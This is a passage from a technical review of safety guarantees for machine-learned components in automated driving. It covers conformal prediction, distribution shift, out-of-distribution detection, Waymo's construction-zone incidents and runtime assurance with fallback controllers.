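where $A$ stands for the assumptions about the input and $G$ for the guarantee, such as "the model locates every dangerous object to within 20 cm". Burton and Herd expect any realistic learned model to make some errors, so they replace this with a probabilistic requirement: among inputs that satisfy $A$, the guarantee must hold with at least an agreed probability.

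A model's probability of failure depends on how often each kind of input occurs, and in an open context nobody knows these frequencies exactly. Suppose a braking model is right on every dry road and wrong on every wet one. If 2% of a test fleet's stops are on wet roads, the measured failure rate will be 2%. In a rainy town where 40% of stops are on wet roads, the same model fails 40% of the time.

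Burton and Herd use Dow's four-level scale of uncertainty. The lower two levels concern chance variation and the statistical confidence in a measured number. The upper two concern whether the evidence is complete and whether anyone knows the structure that produces the outcomes. A thousand stops on the dry track would give excellent results on the lower two levels. The lack of tests on a wet road is a problem on the upper two, and more stops on the dry track would not fix it.

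Assumptions can also stop holding, and Burton and Herd list three reasons: the environment changes, somebody adapts the system to a different task, or experience in the field reveals something new. They conclude that engineers have to keep revising the safety argument after release, using both measurements and qualitative reasoning. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, look for extensions to conventional safety methods and expect that a combination of them "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps. This aim is modest compared with a proof, but it suits a problem in which the missing conditions, by definition, cannot be analysed.

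### Which assumptions researchers write down

The environment is often the weak point of a guarantee, so we would hope to find many explicit assumptions about it. Li and colleagues checked this for cyber-physical systems by extracting 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and labelling each by subject. An assumption could get several labels, so the shares below are out of all 637 labels.

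| Subject of the assumption | Share |
|---|---|
| Modelling: how the model simplifies the system, and whether it is accurate | 53.8% |
| External constraints | 19.0% |
| (part of the above: environment and other agents) | 7.1% |
| Physical system, starting state, actuators and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

These guarantees may depend on the environment more often than its low figure suggests. "Stopping distance is a function of speed" would count as a modelling assumption, but it also assumes that rain does not affect stopping distance. Li and colleagues note that larger abstract models also contain some implicit assumptions about timing and perception. Their survey also could not count assumptions that nobody noticed making, and those matter most in an open context.

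Safety was the most common type of guarantee, at 27% of guarantee labels. Li and colleagues expected assumptions about perception to be prominent there, since missed obstacles and misread lanes cause accidents. But perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance or feasibility guarantees. They suspect that many analyses depend on accurate sensing without stating it as an assumption.

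An assumption about sensing can be precise. One paper in the survey proves safety provided that at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing. An onboard computer can count missing measurements and raise an alarm when more than $k$ of the last $m$ are missing. A comparable condition for "the camera recognises the road surface" is much harder to write, because checking it requires a second, better way to recognise the road surface.

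### What is special to AI

If an engineer had programmed $x^2/14$ into the car by hand instead of fitting a curve to data, the formula would still fail in the rain, because the wet road doubles the stopping distance. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) makes this point about automated driving in general. It responds to the safety researcher Philip Koopman's slogan that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the traditional engineering process in which each stage of design has a matching stage of testing. The paper argues that the open context breaks this process too, whatever technology the car uses.

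They name three problems that come from learned models themselves. Engineers cannot follow how a network with a huge number of parameters reaches its output. A slight change in the input can change the output a lot. The model's behaviour also depends on a data set, which may have wrong labels or gaps. Rueß and Burton had made much the same distinction in 2022, between the difficulty of the task and the properties of a particular technique.

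The distinction helps determine what a proof can contribute. A verifier can address the sensitivity to slight changes, at least for small networks and small input boxes, but it cannot identify conditions that nobody listed, such as wet roads. Replacing the network with an older method would not solve that problem either.

In practice, however, the two kinds of problem are harder to separate. In the formula $x^2/14$, the number 14 is twice the car's deceleration on a dry road, and a reviewer can ask where it comes from and when it would be wrong. A network trained on dry-road data depends on the same deceleration, but no single parameter represents it. The hidden variable exists with or without machine learning, but a reviewer will find it harder to spot in the network. Engineers also tend to choose machine learning for tasks whose inputs they can't describe, such as recognising a pedestrian,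 so learned models are often used where the list of conditions is longest. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge part of this connection, noting that an unknown context also makes it harder to judge whether the training data are representative.

### Unknown conditions in safety standards

The older standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A car that needs 20.6 m to stop on a wet road can crash without any such fault.

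ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this case. Its main idea, as Burton and Herd explain it, is that a system has hidden weaknesses and a triggering condition in the environment turns a weakness into dangerous behaviour. For the car, the weakness is a braking distance that ignores grip, and the triggering condition is rain. Rain is an unknown triggering condition until somebody thinks of it. Engineers can then deal with it, for example by making the car brake earlier. The work is to identify unknown conditions, make the system safe under the known ones, and show that the remaining risk is small enough.

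"Small enough" refers to acceptance criteria that the developers must define, such as a tolerable accident rate. Unknown conditions therefore count as residual risk in the safety case, and a system can be acceptable despite a few failures. A deterministic bound allows no failures, but it can still support one part of the safety case by showing that the braking curve is accurate whenever certain assumptions hold. The residual risk then includes the chance that the assumptions do not hold.

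Nolte and colleagues agree that engineers can reduce this risk but never eliminate it, because some of it comes from the open world. They want manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use and, in severe cases, to take the whole fleet off the road until they fix the problem. Poddey and colleagues say that the acceptable level of risk also changes with public expectations, so a car could stop being acceptably safe without any change to the car or the road.

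In 2019 Poddey and colleagues criticised the draft of ISO 21448 for giving little support for discovering unknown conditions and for lacking a plan for continued validation after release. The draft addressed driver assistance, where a human supervises the system. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, covers monitoring throughout the system's life. According to Nolte and colleagues, however, it assumes that someone has already analysed the safety of the complete vehicle and derived requirements from that analysis. It does not explain how to get from "the car must not hit anyone" to a required accuracy for a network that processes camera images.

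### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Their injury rate is low, but they have repeatedly failed in one kind of situation.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as reporting 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

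Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Around Phoenix, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19, and on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

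It happened again in November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. Another car's apparent attempt to get past a highway patrol traffic break also contributed to the decision. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

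The injury figures are consistent with the ban. An injury rate counts only crashes in which somebody gets hurt, so a car that drives through a work site without hitting anything does not raise it. The rate may also exclude freeways, since an earlier version of Waymo's safety page said its human benchmarks were for surface streets.

An average over many places can also hide large differences between them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes overall, counting those that must be reported to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in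 San Francisco* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

By November, Waymo had known about the problem with construction zones for months and had already tried to correct it. Naming the condition did not solve the problem, because "construction zone" covers countless arrangements of cones, signs, lights and vehicles, and crews set up new ones every night. The car has to recognise each of them, just as the braking car has to recognise a wet road.

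Besides failed recognition, the cars could also put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, according to the federal recall report quoted by The Washington Times. Avoiding hazards and staying out of closed lanes are both sensible rules, but their interaction can cause a failure that a test of either rule alone could miss.

"The car never enters a closed lane" is a deterministic claim, and the first incident in April refuted it. The California restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. A proof would need a description of every possible closure, which nobody has. To calculate a failure rate, we would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly, and the total miles driven don't tell us that.

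## Statistical guarantees and what they assume about new data

A car maker that can accept occasional failures can use conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting intervals around predictions, without knowing how fast the stopping distance can change. The method also requires no norm limit, works with any learned model, and needs the same number of readings for twenty inputs as for one. But a stated share of its intervals may miss the true value, and the guarantee holds only if new data resemble the old.

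### Conformal prediction step by step

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with a version called split conformal prediction. For the braking car and a target of 80%, it goes as follows:

1. Fit a model $s$ to one set of stops.
2. Make nine more stops, called calibration stops, and record how far off the model is each time. Suppose the errors, in order of size, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6 m.
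3. Multiply 80% by 9 + 1, which gives 8, and take the eighth smallest error, 0.9 m.
4. For every new stop, predict $s(x)$ plus or minus 0.9 m. If the model predicts 10.3 m at 12 m/s, the interval is 9.4 m to 11.2 m.

This works because, if the new stop and the nine calibration stops all happen under the same conditions, the new stop's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The interval contains the new distance if the new error is among the eight smallest, which has a probability of 8 in 10. This argument holds for any model. Even a model that always predicted zero would get the same 80%, but its interval would be too wide to be useful.

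In general, with $n$ calibration stops and an acceptable failure probability $\delta$, the method takes the error $q$ whose rank is $(1-\delta)(n+1)$, rounded up. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\,|y_{n+1} - s(x_{n+1})| \le q\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta ,$$

where $y_{n+1}$ is the next measured distance, including its measurement error. The one assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new data is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable.

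If the rank is higher than $n$, no finite interval can provide the guarantee. A 90% guarantee therefore requires at least 9 calibration stops, a 99% guarantee requires 99, and limiting the failure rate to one in a million requires 999,999. No number of stops is enough for 100%. The required number of stops does not depend on the number of inputs, whereas the cone bound needed about 3.4 million tests to guarantee an error of 1 m with four inputs.

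The probability also averages over the calibration stops. Nine stops may happen to go unusually well and give an interval that is too narrow. If the stops are independent, the interval in the example has about a one in five chance of containing fewer than 70% of later stops. A larger calibration set makes this less likely.

### Coverage on average and coverage for each input

Coverage is the probability that a prediction interval contains the new value. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Intervals with 95% coverage on average could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage among older patients is high enough to keep the average at 95%.

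The same can happen with the car. Suppose 2% of stops are on wet roads, and a 90% interval extends about 1 m either side of the prediction. A wet stop from 12 m/s is about 10 m longer than the model predicts, so the interval misses every wet stop, but the guarantee still holds because it allows misses on 10% of all stops.

One remedy is to calibrate wet and dry stops separately, which guarantees the coverage in each group. Each group then needs its own calibration stops, so a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 wet stops. The designers also have to think of wet roads beforehand, and the car has to detect when it is on one.

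Ideally, the coverage would hold at every single input:

$$\Pr\big[\,y_{n+1} \in C(x_{n+1}) \;\big|\; x_{n+1} = x\,\big] \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every } x,$$

where $C(x)$ is the interval at input $x$. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method can achieve this for every possible distribution only by giving useless answers. If the inputs vary continuously, so that no exact value ever repeats, the interval at any given input must be infinitely long with probability at least $1-\delta$. Barber and colleagues credit the result to earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman.

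The proof, sketched here for a 90% target, uses a speed of 12.25 m/s and an absurd stopping distance of 1,000 m. It compares the real world with a second world that is identical except that one stop in a million happens at exactly 12.25 m/s and takes exactly 1,000 m. In the second world, every stop from exactly 12.25 m/s takes 1,000 m, so the method must include 1,000 m at that speed at least 90% of the time. But a set of 100 training stops has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing one of these odd stops, and without one, the data look the same as data from the real world. The method must therefore include 1,000 m at that speed in the real world too, at least 89.99% of the time. Making the odd stops rarer brings this figure as close to 90% as we like, and the same argument works for any other distance.

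The odd stops are another version of the spike between two readings. A rate limit would rule them out, which is why a cone bound can be finite and still hold at every input. Without such a limit, smooth-looking data do not help, because the theorem applies to every distribution with continuous inputs, including well-behaved ones. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for intervals for the average or median output.

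Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to get this is to use 99.5% intervals. These miss only 0.5% of the whole population, so even if all the misses fall in one such subgroup, its miss rate is at most 5%. They are usually much wider than 95% intervals, but Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can produce shorter ones on average.

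Intervals can be narrower if the guarantee covers only certain subgroups, such as patients similar to a given patient, and the family of subgroups is simple relative to the amount of data. If "similar" means within some distance in a space of $d$ inputs, the negative result still applies when $d$ is at least $2n + 1$, where $n$ is the number of data points. For photographs made of 3,072 numbers, it applies to any data set of up to 1,535 photographs.

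### Two worlds that the data cannot tell apart

So far, new data have come from the same source as the old. Suppose instead that a company trains a car's classifier to judge from pictures whether a road has normal grip, then sells the car in another country. The company has labelled pictures from home and thousands of unlabelled ones from the new country. Half of the new pictures show dark, shiny asphalt, which appears in none of the pictures from home.

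In one possible world, the shiny asphalt is fresh tar with normal grip. In another, it is wet. The company's data are identical in both worlds, so it ends up with the same classifier. For each shiny picture, the classifier is right in one world and wrong in the other. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the shares of all new pictures that are shiny and misjudged in the two worlds, then

$$e_1 + e_2 = 0.5 ,$$

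so at least one of them is 25% or more. A classifier that judges every shiny road to have normal grip has $e_1 = 0$ and $e_2 = 0.5$. Any error bound that the company calculates from its data is also the same in both worlds, so it has to allow for the 50%. A probabilistic bound does not escape the argument, because the data are equally likely in both worlds.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) calls bounding the error under distribution shift "fundamentally impossible without assumptions". *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) takes the same view and describes the research problem as a search for assumptions of the right strength. Assumptions that are too strong do not hold even approximately in real problems, and those that are too weak have no practical consequences.

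### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The system could detect that the shiny asphalt is unfamiliar and make no prediction about it, an approach called out-of-distribution detection. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies when such detection is possible. The detector trains only on familiar inputs, then has to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs in a mixture of both.

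They prove a no-free-lunch theorem about the pairs of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar, that the designers consider possible. It has two conditions:

- **Any split can occur.** However large a number $m$ we name, there are $m$ inputs that the possible pairs divide into familiar and unfamiliar in every conceivable way. (In technical terms, the VC dimension is infinite.)
- **Frequencies are unrestricted.** If a pair is possible, so is every other pair that occupies the same two regions, however often each input occurs within them.

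Under these conditions, no number of training examples fixed in advance can guarantee a good detector for every possible pair. Intuitively, after $N$ examples, at least $N$ out of $2N$ inputs have not appeared. Each of those could be familiar or unfamiliar, and there is no way to tell which from the examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri also look at which extra assumptions make detection possible. In some cases, a detector can keep collecting examples until it has enough, but nobody can say beforehand how many it will need.

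| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Possible if the number of examples is open-ended? | Possible with a number fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | no | no |
| A gap of known width separates them | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
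| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex (two or more inputs) | no | no |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density | yes | no |

In the first row, familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, but they could still lie arbitrarily close together, so a cautious detector has to reject nearly everything it has not seen before. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, no detector can guarantee an expected error rate below 9% in every such case, compared with 10% for calling every input familiar.

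If the width of the gap is known, the detector can be set to accept only inputs within that distance of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and this part of the guarantee is deterministic. Only the rate at which the detector rejects familiar inputs is probabilistic. Someone still has to supply the width of the gap, as with a Lipschitz constant.

Garov and Chaudhuri think that detecting unfamiliar inputs may be more feasible than earlier theory suggested, because the unfamiliar inputs in popular benchmarks tend to lie far from the familiar ones. Clear ice on a dark road is a harder case. If it looks exactly like dry asphalt, the familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap, and no detector that uses only the picture can separate them.

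### Betting on a simple truth

Rosenfeld and Garg do without a detector and bound the average error on the new data. They have a trained classifier $h$, labelled old data and unlabelled new data. They then train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with $h$ on the old data and to disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. For any classifier $c$, the disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h, c) = (\text{disagreement on new data}) - (\text{disagreement on old data}) .$$

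If $c$ gives the true labels, disagreement with $c$ is error, so the error of $h$ on new data equals its error on old data plus $\Delta(h, \text{truth})$. Calculating this last term requires labels for the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that this term is no larger than the critic's discrepancy, which they can measure.

Suppose $h$ is wrong on 5% of the old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old data and 22% of the new. The error on new data is then at most 5% + (22% − 2%) = 25%, plus an allowance for sampling. With 10,000 examples from each source and 99% confidence, the allowance is 3.4 percentage points. With only 68 new examples, as in some of their tests, it is about 19 points.

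The critic has to be simple, a linear function of the features the network has already learned. If every simple labelling that fits the old data implies a low error on the new data, Rosenfeld and Garg consider a low error more likely than a very complex true labelling. In the shiny asphalt example, the bound is large if a simple rule could label those pictures as wet and small if only a contrived rule could.

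The tests covered 11 image data sets with many kinds of shift. The table also includes the earlier method whose estimates were most often high enough, though that method was designed to give accurate estimates rather than an upper limit.

| Method | Bounds that held | Average distance from the true error | Bounds that held after domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic uses all features | 100% | 28 points | 100% |
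| Critic uses the network's output scores | 98.9% | 15 points | 75% |
| Same, without the sampling allowance | 75.6% | 8 points | 41.7% |
| Earlier estimate | 30% | 7 points | 18.3% |

The last column shows a failure that Rosenfeld and Garg predicted. Domain-adversarial training makes the network's representations of old and new data similar, so it is hard to train a critic that disagrees with the model on one but not the other. The critic's discrepancy therefore stays small even if the true error is large.

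They also point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The argument for the assumption is that it has usually held on benchmarks and that the true labelling is probably simple. Both are reasonable grounds for guessing that the assumption will hold in a new country, but an engineer cannot check either one there without labels from that country.

### Learners that certify or refuse

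Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, describe algorithms that may refuse to produce a model at all. The algorithm receives labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs. It then either rejects the new data or returns a model $h$, under two conditions that each hold with probability at least $1-\delta$:

- **Soundness.** If the algorithm accepts, the error of $h$ on new data is at most $\text{opt} + \lambda + \epsilon$.
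- **Completeness.** If the old and new inputs follow the same distribution, the algorithm accepts.

Here $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error any network of the chosen type achieves on the old data, and $\lambda$ is the lowest total error a single such network achieves on old and new data together. Completeness rules out an algorithm that always refuses.

The algorithm decides by calculating a set of features from the old and new inputs and comparing how they vary. If they vary similarly enough, any combination of features that is small on average over the old inputs is also small over the new ones, so a good fit to the old data carries over to the new data. The proof assumes nothing about the new inputs, but it requires the old inputs to have few extreme values and the labels in both data sets to be limited in size. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some limit on the new labels is unavoidable.

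The two-world argument still applies because $\lambda$ depends on the unknown new labels. Suppose every stop is from 12 m/s, with dry roads in the old data and wet ones in the new. The inputs are identical, so the algorithm has to accept. But the stopping distance doubles from 10.3 m to 20.6 m, and no single prediction fits both, so $\lambda$ is 10.3 m. The certificate is correct, but it allows an error of more than 10 m, and nobody can tell from the data that $\lambda$ is so large.

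The results are theorems about what an algorithm can do in a given time. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth neurons and bounded inputs, the running time grows only polynomially. For deeper networks with more general neurons, the exponent in the running-time bound doubles with each extra layer.

Rejecting a whole country's data is drastic, and it would be better for a car to reject single pictures. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to use a learner that can only accept or reject all its inputs together to build one that rejects individual inputs. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) argues for wider use of algorithms that check their own assumptions, which it calls "self-certifying". Such algorithms can check an assumption about inputs, because they have access to the inputs, but not one about missing labels.

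### Conformal prediction when the data change

Several methods keep conformal prediction but replace the assumption of exchangeability with a description of how the data change. The most precise description is a known change in how often each input occurs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration stops were on wet roads, and the car moves to a town where 40% are. If the distances on each surface stay the same, we can count each wet stop 20 times (40% divided by 2%) and each dry stop 0.61 times (60% divided by 98%). The wet stops then carry 40% of the weight, so the threshold for 90% coverage falls among their errors. For stops from 12 m/s, the interval grows from about 1 m to about 10 m on either side.

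Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this weighting restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and every condition in the new town was possible in the old data. If the calibration stops could never have included ice, no weight can make up for that. In practice, engineers have to estimate the weights (*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, 2026).

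A cruder assumption limits only the size of the change. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if this distance is at most $\rho$, coverage falls by at most $\rho$. If the share of wet stops rises from 2% to 40%, the distance is 0.38, so a 90% guarantee falls to 52%. If the original interval misses every wet stop, its actual coverage in the rainy town is about 55%, only about three percentage points above the guarantee.

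*C-GRPO* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems, with a target of 88%. Coverage stayed well above the guaranteed minimum on much harder science questions, but a user with a new kind of question still has to know $\rho$.

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes methods for slow change that give recent readings more weight. The coverage they lose depends on the weights and on how far the distribution has drifted, so they need a limit on the drift. The change on the first night of frost would probably exceed any limit based on the summer's data.

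New labels help more than any of these assumptions. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses a small labelled sample from the new population and makes no assumption about how that population differs from the old one. It uses part of the sample to train an audit model, which predicts where the old classifier is likely to be wrong, and the rest to calibrate. The method guarantees average coverage, and a second version also guarantees coverage within groups of inputs that the audit model rates as more or less reliable. In tests, the method covered difficult inputs substantially better than existing approaches. However, the new sample has to be exchangeable with later data, so the population must not change again. That is a strong assumption in fraud detection, the paper's own example, because criminals keep adapting.

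When new data has no labels, the classifier's own predictions can replace them. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) assume that the inputs for each label have shifted by a limited amount. They derive a minimum coverage from that limit and the classifier's performance on old data. In tests on three standard image data sets, their method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger sets of possible answers.

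### Which changes each kind of bound survives

A cone bound places conditions only on the function, while conformal prediction places them only on how often each input occurs. The table compares the two for the car, using dry-road tests for both.

| Situation | Cone bound with $L = 3$ | Conformal interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers brake more often from high speeds, within the tested range | valid | may fail more often than promised |
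| A controller chooses each speed in light of earlier results | valid | no guarantee |
| The brakes have always had a fault between 12.2 and 12.3 m/s | invalid, because the slope exceeds 3 | valid on average, though it may miss every stop in that range |
| The road becomes wet | invalid | invalid |

In the third row, the conformal guarantee holds because it is the weaker of the two, but it is of little use to a driver who often brakes from 12.25 m/s. In the last row, both guarantees fail because the same speed now leads to a different braking distance. Statistical methods that allow for such a change need either labels from the new conditions or a limit on how different those conditions can be.

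*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) expresses that limit as a set of distributions. It uses several training sets, each from a different source, to construct a convex set of distributions, and assumes that this set includes the distribution of the new data. The error bounds then hold, with a stated probability, for every distribution in the set, much as a deterministic bound holds for every function that fits the readings. If the set contains the distributions for a dry town and a rainy one, it also contains every mixture of the two. It may not contain the distribution for a town with icy roads, and data from the first two towns cannot show how much larger the set would have to be to include it.

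## Keeping a system inside the conditions its bound covers

The limit of 13.4 m on the car's stopping distance from 12 m/s holds only on a dry road. If nobody can extend the bound to wet roads, the car can still rely on it on dry ones, provided it checks the road while driving and does something simpler when the check fails. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Its usual parts are:

- **Operating domain:** the declared conditions under which people may use the system.
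- **Monitors:** programs that check, during operation, whether those conditions and the bound's other assumptions still hold.
- **Fallback controller:** a simple controller with a safety proof, which can take over.
- **Safety filter:** a program that alters an unsafe command, in designs that don't hand over control completely.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. An unverified controller runs the machine, and a decision module hands control to a verified one when the machine nears the limits of safe operation. *GURU* (2026) lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. The design is attractive for learned controllers because it doesn't require verifying them.

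### Declaring a domain and checking it

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The operating domain requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway with standard markings. The aircraft must also be inside an approach cone defined by six ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. Sensors on an aircraft could supply the six values to check against these ranges. The data set has no weather information, however, so the monitor checks only the cone.

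Another monitor rejects pictures whose brightness, saturation, variety or number of edges is unusual compared with the training pictures. A further one rejects a prediction if values inside the network fall outside the ranges seen in correct predictions. The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of runways that were not in the training data. The first two columns of figures are shares of all pictures, and the last is calculated from them.

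| Monitor | Mistakes rejected | Correct predictions rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Picture properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors catch about half of the mistakes, but they reject so many correct predictions that Dario and colleagues consider the system's availability too low for safety-critical use. As the last column shows, rejecting 41% of the pictures lowers the error rate among the rest by only 2.5 percentage points, and the first two monitors do little better than rejecting pictures at random. However, a domain monitor is meant to reject conditions that the safety evidence does not cover, not to predict mistakes, so it should reject those conditions even if the network performs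 well in them.

### When it is safe to switch

A monitor must raise the alarm while the fallback controller can still help. Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states, from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe if it takes over immediately. A car travelling at 12 m/s on a dry road stops within 13.4 m, so its state is in $R$ if it has 14 m of clear road ahead, but not if it has 9 m.

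Let $T$ be the longest possible time from one check until the fallback can act on the result of the next. The learned controller may stay in charge only if

$$\text{Reach}(x, T) \subseteq R ,$$

where $x$ is the current state and $\text{Reach}(x, T)$ contains every state the system could enter within time $T$, whatever the learned controller commands. If one check passes and the next one fails, the first check guarantees that the system is still in $R$ when the fallback takes over.

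*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, proves safety for a rule of this kind. Its monitor and fallback controller each run at least once every $\Delta$ seconds, so $T = 2\Delta$. The proof needs only the range of commands the learned controller can issue. Control returns to the learned controller once the system is far enough inside $R$ that no command could take it out of $R$ within another $2\Delta$ seconds.

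The delay can matter a great deal. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, simulate a car whose laser scanner measures the road twice a second. Suppose the braking car has such a scanner and needs another 0.3 s to process a scan and trigger the brakes, so that $T$ is 0.8 s. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates during that time, say at 3 m/s². The car then covers

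$$12 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.8^2 = 10.6 \text{ m}$$

and reaches 14.4 m/s. From that speed, the cone bound gives a stopping distance of at most 14.0 + 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 15.5 m.

| Delay $T$ | Distance before braking | Proven stopping distance | Clear road needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 13.4 m | 13.4 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.2 m | 14.3 m | 15.5 m |
| 0.8 s | 10.6 m | 15.5 m | 26.1 m |

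The delay of 0.8 s therefore adds 12.7 m, almost doubling the distance. If the scanner reliably detects stationary obstacles up to 30 m away, the car could drive at 19.2 m/s with no delay but only 13.0 m/s with the 0.8 s delay.

These figures still assume a dry road, because the fallback uses the same tyres to brake. On a wet road the car would need 40.2 m, so it must always keep that distance unless it can confirm that the road ahead is dry.

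### Altering a command

A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest one that keeps the system recoverable, which is less drastic than taking over completely when the command is only slightly too aggressive. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s with 15 m of clear road, and a filter checks every 0.1 s with no further delay. The learned controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². After 0.1 s the car would be travelling at 12.3 m/s with 13.8 m left, and it might need 14.3 m to stop. The filter cuts the acceleration to 1.3 m/s², the most that leaves enough room.

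For the car, the recoverable states follow from the stopping distance. In general they are harder to find, and *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) describes three approaches. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible set but becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Control barrier functions use a formula to describe a set, which may be smaller. Predictive filters define the set implicitly by solving an optimisation problem during operation.

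In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) prefer switching controllers to using a filter. Near the edge of the safe set, a filter can turn on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the machine. For some machines, the filter's optimisation is also too hard to finish reliably within one control step.

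### From the model to the robot

Jäger and colleagues tested their switching rule on a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They first computed the recoverable states, from which a simple path-following controller provably returns to the path without breaking this limit. Then they reversed the main controller's steering commands. The decision module predicted the robot's state some steps of 0.05 s ahead and switched if that state was not recoverable.

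In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, one step was enough. Over 4,000 runs, the simulated robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. The real robot did much worse on circular tracks.

| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
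| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The deterministic guarantee covers only the model, because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the lag between a command and the motion. A longer look-ahead compensates for these effects, but Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial. The evidence for the robot is therefore statistical. There were no violations in 70 interventions, but the true violation rate could still be as high as 4% (at 95% confidence, if the interventions are independent).

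The robot then drove an urban test track with a network that had learned to imitate a human driver. With a look-ahead of 12 steps, the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. Three runs are a small sample, but they show that a fallback need not interfere much with a good learned controller.

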